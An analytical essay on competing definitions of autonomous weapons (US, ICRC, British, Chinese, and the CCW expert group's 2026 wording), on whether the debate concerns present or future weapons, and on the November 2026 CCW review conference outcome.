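Armed forces plainly wanted swarms. American programmes such as Golden Horde produced only tests for years before small groups of cooperating drones came into regular use in Ukraine. This sequence of public ambition, visible failures and modest success is to be expected when technical difficulty holds a weapon back. Weapons that set their own goals have no comparable history of failed prototypes, which suggests that few armies have asked for them.

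Commanders have eagerly adopted Maven and similar software, which proposes targets and options, but they still decide what to pursue. There is little sign that they want a weapon to make that decision for them.

However, the record does not rule out the technical explanation. General-purpose language models that could draft a military plan became widely available only in the last few years of the decade, so armies have had little time to turn them into weapons. The state of the technology is enough to explain why no weapons set their own goals before then. Only the last few years provide evidence about whether commanders would refuse a machine that could set goals well, and the machines available in those years still made serious mistakes.

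The directive is a weaker explanation than its prominence in the debate suggests. It binds only the United States, allows weapons to select their own targets and can be waived in emergencies. If it were the main obstacle, Russia could have gone further than the United States. Russia has apparently gone further in letting drones select targets, but not in letting them set the purpose of an attack.

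## How definitions decide whether the debate is about present or future weapons

A warship's Phalanx gun in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under the American definition but was not under the one Britain used for years, although both navies have the gun and know what it does. People using different definitions can therefore disagree about whether the talks on autonomous weapons concern equipment already at sea or machines nobody has built.

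### The American and Red Cross tests

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The Congressional Research Service points out that this test depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the directive, describes its first major update, made in January 2023, in *NOTEWORTHY* (Scharre 2023). The update shortened "human operator" to "operator", but the test stayed the same because, as Sari (2026) notes, the directive defines an operator as a person.

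The directive counts supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon, so the Phalanx is autonomous even though its crew can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likens this category to today's precision-guided weapons. The operator may select an individual target or a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks. Three drones can therefore count as semi-autonomous even if they divide that formation among themselves and each picks its own tank.

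The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similar definition, based on a weapon's "critical functions", those involved in selecting and attacking targets. Navigation isn't one of them, however advanced the software. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's evidence to a British parliamentary committee, gives the example of an armed drone that takes off, navigates and manoeuvres by itself. People could still have meaningful control of its violence if they chose the targets and fired.

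The American and ICRC definitions can differ on weapons sent against a group of targets. According to the ICRC's 2021 position, the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. An officer who sends drones against a tank formation has chosen the formation but not the individual tanks. The ICRC's definition may therefore cover drones that the Pentagon would call semi-autonomous.

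### The British and Chinese tests

Britain's threshold was much higher. An autonomous system had to be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and decide on a course of action without depending on human oversight. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, traces this language to a 2011 defence ministry definition, which added that the system's individual actions might not be predictable. To meet this threshold, a machine ordered to take a hill would have to understand why its commander wanted it taken, which is close to what Roff meant by self-determination.

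Under this definition, the ministry could say it neither operated lethal autonomous weapons nor planned to develop any, even though its warships carried the Phalanx. Enemark urged the government to bring its definition closer to the American and ICRC ones. British policy now emphasises what people must do. A November 2024 policy document requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. That standard can apply to a weapon whether or not it can understand anyone's intent.

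China set out five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon in April 2018:

- It carries a sufficient payload and is meant to kill.
- No person intervenes or has control during the entire task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- It learns from its surroundings and may "expand its functions and capabilities in a way exceeding human expectations".

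If a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition, an off switch is enough to exempt it. Wyatt notes that this requirement excludes the Phalanx. The fourth characteristic adds little to a ban, because the laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.

In the same month, China backed a ban on using such weapons, and campaigners at first celebrated. Wyatt argues that the definition left out much of the developing market for autonomous weapons. A 2022 Chinese working paper used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and treated weapons that stay under human control as acceptable. The criteria are a negotiating position and are not binding on anyone, including China.

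### The wording states accepted in September 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts spent much of its 2024–2026 mandate on its own characterisation of autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2025) records the provisional version of November 2024, which covered weapons that could "identify and/or select" a target and engage it. By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) required a weapon to do all three, which narrowed the category.

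The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable" of all three steps without its operator intervening, and must engage the target "in a way that results in loss of life". Under this description, the system does not have to understand intent, learn or set goals.

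In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari calls the wording a mixed success. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean parts the weapon needs to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. The group's Chair said the new phrase meant the same thing. Sari doubts this, because components can operate together much more loosely. For example, one sensor might find a target today and a different one tomorrow.

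The word "capable" widens the category further. Sari warns that sensors and analytical software might count as parts of a weapon merely because they could contribute to an attack, and states might then have to review their legality as they do for weapons. On that reading, paragraph 25 could cover a targeting network such as Maven if it ever ran without human approval. By contrast, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn do not class such software as a weapon system as militaries use it today, because it recommends targets to people who then decide.

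The phrase about loss of life could exclude weapons that destroy only equipment. An earlier version from the Chair, which Sari's 2026 paper quotes, did not contain the phrase. A Phalanx normally shoots at missiles, but it can also hit a crewed aircraft, as one belonging to the Japanese navy did in 1996. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, that may be enough to include the Phalanx.

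### Five definitions applied to five weapons

The entries in this table are interpretations of the wording, not official rulings. The imagined weapon receives a broad order, such as to hold a river line, and chooses its own objectives, but its crew can recall it.

| | United States | ICRC | Britain (former) | China | CCW expert group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes | Yes | No | No | Arguable |
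| Harpy | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Drone that locks on to a marked target | No | No | No | No | No |
| Swarmer group | Depends on what the operator approves | Depends on what the operator approves | No | No | Depends on what the operator approves |
| Imagined weapon that picks its own objectives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Status in December 2026 | In force for the Pentagon, with an update ordered | In use by the ICRC, binding on nobody | No longer the basis of policy | Negotiating position | Adopted by consensus, not binding |

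The Harpy counts under paragraph 25 because an attack on a radar can kill the radar's crew. Whether Swarmer's drone groups count depends on which of the reported procedures a unit follows. If the operator approves only an area, the drones may be selecting targets themselves.

The Chinese column has no "yes" entries. Even a weapon that chose its own objectives, which no fielded weapon is known to do, would fall outside China's definition if its crew could call it back.

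### The premise that the future argument leaves out

The finding that few deployed weapons have self-determination may seem to show that the autonomous weapons debate is about the future. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Few, if any, deployed weapons have self-determination.
2. A weapon is autonomous only if it has self-determination.
3. Therefore few, if any, deployed weapons are autonomous, and the debate is mainly about future ones.

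The conclusion depends on the second step, which is easy to leave unstated. Roff's survey supports the first step, at least for setting goals, but no survey of weapons can establish the second, because counting how many weapons have an ability doesn't show whether a weapon needs that ability to be autonomous.

Suppose 40 of the 284 weapons in the survey could select and attack targets without approval, and two of those could also set goals. Under the American test, 40 weapons (14%) would be autonomous. If autonomy required goal setting, only two (less than 1%) would be. People using the two definitions could agree on every fact about the weapons and still disagree about whether autonomous weapons were already common.

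The number of existing weapons that count as autonomous also depends on how demanding the definition is. The American definition would cover at least most of the 49 systems that Boulanin and Verbruggen's SIPRI study found could attack without a person's direct involvement, but nothing in the study suggests that any of them understood a commander's intent.

Few people state the second step this baldly. Britain's former definition came closest, and China's requires learning, one of the five abilities in Roff's index. Wyatt rejects both definitions as too remote from the weapons that states are developing, but also distinguishes "truly" autonomous weapons from "highly automated" ones and finds no acknowledged deployment of a truly autonomous weapon. Roff built her dataset after the ICRC had asked for more information about existing weapons, so she clearly thought those weapons mattered to the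 debate.

### Why someone might require self-determination

A low threshold for autonomy would cover weapons that hardly anyone wants to ban. The Phalanx gun has protected sailors for decades, and a navy that had to give it up would be more exposed to missiles. If "autonomous weapon" includes the Phalanx, a treaty banning autonomous weapons would probably lose the support of every country whose ships depend on it.

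Frank Sauer made this argument clearly in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016), shortly before Roff's finding appeared. He wrote that "only precursor systems and technology demonstrators" existed. He classed the Phalanx as automatic because it is fixed to a ship, fires at objects and repeats programmed actions within tight limits. An autonomous weapon would operate without supervision in open, changing surroundings, attack a variety of targets over a long period and perhaps learn. Sauer thought diplomats in Geneva tacitly understood that their main subject was future mobile weapons.

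Sauer's threshold is lower than self-determination, since a weapon could meet it without choosing its own goals. The Harpy comes close because it can hunt for radars over open country for hours without supervision. It falls short mainly because it attacks only one type of target. Sauer conceded that the line between automatic and autonomous was artificial and that autonomy was a continuum. He also acknowledged that automatic systems aimed at people on borders already raised some of the same questions.

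Another reason to require self-determination is that weapons capable of it would create a new kind of problem. When a Phalanx hits the wrong aircraft, investigators can ask who set the speed limits and who switched the gun to automatic. If a weapon ordered to hold a river decides to attack a village, there may be no one who chose anything like that attack. Someone who thinks existing law deals well enough with the Phalanx could reasonably want a separate word for a weapon that sets its own goals.

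But this justifies writing different rules for different autonomous weapons, not calling only one of them autonomous. Sauer himself suggested exempting systems used solely to protect human life by shooting at incoming munitions. Similarly, the Pentagon classes the Phalanx as autonomous but exempts supervised ship defences from its senior review.

### Why many people reject that requirement

A weapon can kill the wrong person without setting any goals. Enemark gives the example of the Harpy, which attacks radars. Officers limit its area and flying time, but people may approach the radar after launch, and the weapon does not appear to be designed to abandon its attack if they do. The drone that killed three people beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was reportedly looking for propane tanks at a place its operators had chosen, and it would not have met the British or Chinese definition.

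The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries troops. The bus may be a lawful target during that journey, but it is protected again if it has gone back to carrying civilians by the time a weapon finds it. A tank or military radar is much less likely to change status. The ICRC also finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of hitting civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A weapon that selects the wrong target creates these dangers whether or not it set its own goal.

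Defenders of a high threshold can reply that attackers have the same legal duties with every weapon, including a rifle, and that new duties need a further justification, such as a machine that makes decisions of a new kind. This is a fair objection to some treaty proposals. However, it concerns whether existing law is enough, and a government can consider existing law sufficient while accepting that the Harpy is autonomous.

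A very high threshold also makes a ban easy to support. Wyatt thinks it highly unlikely that any state would deploy a weapon it couldn't switch off or bring back under control. A government could therefore endorse a ban on such weapons without giving up anything it has or wants. Enemark observes that officials sometimes justify a weapon by saying it isn't "fully autonomous", even if software has taken over enough functions to reduce human control to an unacceptable level.

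The case against requiring self-determination is stronger. The main practical objection to a low threshold is that it covers useful defensive weapons, but those can be exempted. A high threshold leaves weapons that already select targets out of the discussion, and there is no comparable remedy for that.

### Rules for present weapons and later ones

States can regulate today's weapons and prepare for future ones if they define autonomy by what weapons already do, then make the rules stricter as a weapon's effects become harder to foresee. The draft that went into the expert group's final session took this approach. According to the ICRC's working paper, the draft prohibited using a lethal autonomous weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It also called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

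Under such rules, an officer might be allowed to launch a Harpy over an uninhabited coast with only military radars, but not over a town where radars stand beside homes. The prohibition would probably rule out the imagined weapon without mentioning goal setting, because a commander who doesn't know what the weapon will attack can hardly anticipate its effects. For the same reason, it would also cover a weapon that learned new targets during a mission.

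The ICRC supported the draft and called paragraph 25 a "workable and principled definition", but wanted to add two rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The second would let other autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. The Phalanx could still shoot at missiles under both rules. Earlier drafts had included the second rule, but negotiators removed it.

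UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly recommended in 2023 that states conclude a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He also recommended regulating all other autonomous weapons.

Sauer later moved in this direction. His 2021 article in the ICRC's journal, *Stepping back from the brink*, argues for a binding obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The article is about regulating autonomy in weapons systems, so its argument doesn't depend on classifying each weapon as "autonomous" or a "precursor". The obligation would apply to weapons already in service as well as to later ones.

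Even if the debate were entirely about future weapons, states could still disagree about whether to act now or wait. In 2016, Sauer thought a ban would be easier because autonomous weapons did not yet exist, so no army would have to give anything up. CCW states had already banned blinding laser weapons in advance, though Sauer warned that autonomous weapons mattered more to armed forces than blinding lasers did. A government could instead argue that it is too early to write rules for machines whose features nobody knows.

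Horowitz and Kahn also object to a simple division between present and future. They regard autonomy as a spectrum and think people should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. They trace self-guidance back to a 1916 "electric dog" that followed light. Its inventor promised similar guidance for boats and torpedoes. This history is a good argument against treating autonomy as new. But an officer can't determine from a spectrum alone which weapons need a legal review, so a rule still has to set a threshold.

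### The proposal to update the Pentagon's definitions

In a July 2026 article in Just Security, Noah Tan proposed updating the American definitions without replacing them. Tan wanted the Pentagon to use its revision of Directive 3000.09 to clarify how the definitions apply to current weapons and to possible future software.

The meaning of "specific target group" can determine whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. The Pentagon's examples include "a particular formation of enemy tanks" and a particular flight of aircraft. Tan infers that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but notes that the Pentagon doesn't specify how narrow a group must be.

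His example of drones launched at a tank formation that an aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier shows why this matters. If the tanks can cover 30 kilometres an hour, each may be up to ten kilometres from where the aircraft saw it, anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. The circle keeps growing while the drones fly, and it could contain other tanks that no officer selected. A drone that attacks any tank in the circle is searching for a type of target, much as a Harpy searches for radars. A useful update could limit how old the sighting may be and how far the drones may search, or require a new decision once the tanks have scattered.

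Tan also wants the directive to address AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, and networks in which no single weapon contains most of the autonomy. It is unclear whether the present definitions cover them. Tan's proposal is more modest than the CSIS plan to count the whole kill chain as a weapon system, and would probably be easier to adopt because it keeps a test that officials have used since 2012.

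Clearer definitions would not settle how much human involvement is enough. Tan cites a 2016 American statement that the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. Horowitz and Kahn think the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic arose partly from a misunderstanding over more basic terms, because the company's "fully autonomous weapons" did not mean the same thing as the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems".

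### What states wanted by November 2026

Support for a treaty had grown since 2016, when Sauer counted 14 countries in favour of a preventive ban. In September 2025, Brazil read a statement on behalf of 42 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. A year later, the total had passed 70 (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) reports that 66 of those states were parties to the CCW, just over half of its 128 members.

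Stop Killer Robots' count rose to 98 during the November conference, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The figures measure different things. Jurist explains that the 98 states either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment than accepting a particular text. The totals also come from the campaign and its research team, although they rest on public statements that others can check.

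Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Most participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governed autonomous technologies. These positions do not depend on whether autonomous weapons exist yet, since a state can want new rules for present weapons or think existing law is adequate for future ones.

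### The review conference of 16 to 21 November

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva to decide what should follow the expert group's report. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but a clear majority backed a proposal early in the week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. About a dozen states wanted to finish negotiating within one year.

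The CCW works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. By Thursday evening, delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed text, around the proposal's main provisions. "Consider and formulate" appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", though Løvold reports that nobody seemed sure what that was. As the talks ran into Saturday morning, supporters of a treaty gave up the promise of a protocol and then the requirement for binding provisions.

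At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three both had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold openly favours a treaty, and some of the account concerns closed meetings, but Jurist confirms the outcome and names the United States and Russia as opponents of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The commitment to a treaty by 2028 was dropped. Instead, the expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and will recommend at the end whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

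Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward" after more than a decade of talks. The ICRC regretted that it included no clear mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are understandable, because states now have a drafting process with an end date, but any one of them can still stop it from producing binding rules.

Both sides of the wider argument can cite weapons already in use. Nicole van Rooijen, head of Stop Killer Robots, said after the conference that autonomous weapons technology "is being deployed on the battlefield" and that delay puts civilians at risk. Those who think existing law is enough can point to systems such as the Patriot and the Phalanx, which have been in service for decades and which Horowitz and Kahn cite as evidence that autonomy is not new. The Patriot's record supports both arguments, because it has long defended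 troops and cities but shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

Sari expects the questions about the definition that paragraph 25 left unresolved to resurface in future negotiations. A government that wants to protect weapons it already has could ask for a higher threshold, as Britain and China once proposed. It could instead accept the low threshold and seek an exemption for particular uses, which would at least require it to name the weapons it wanted to keep.
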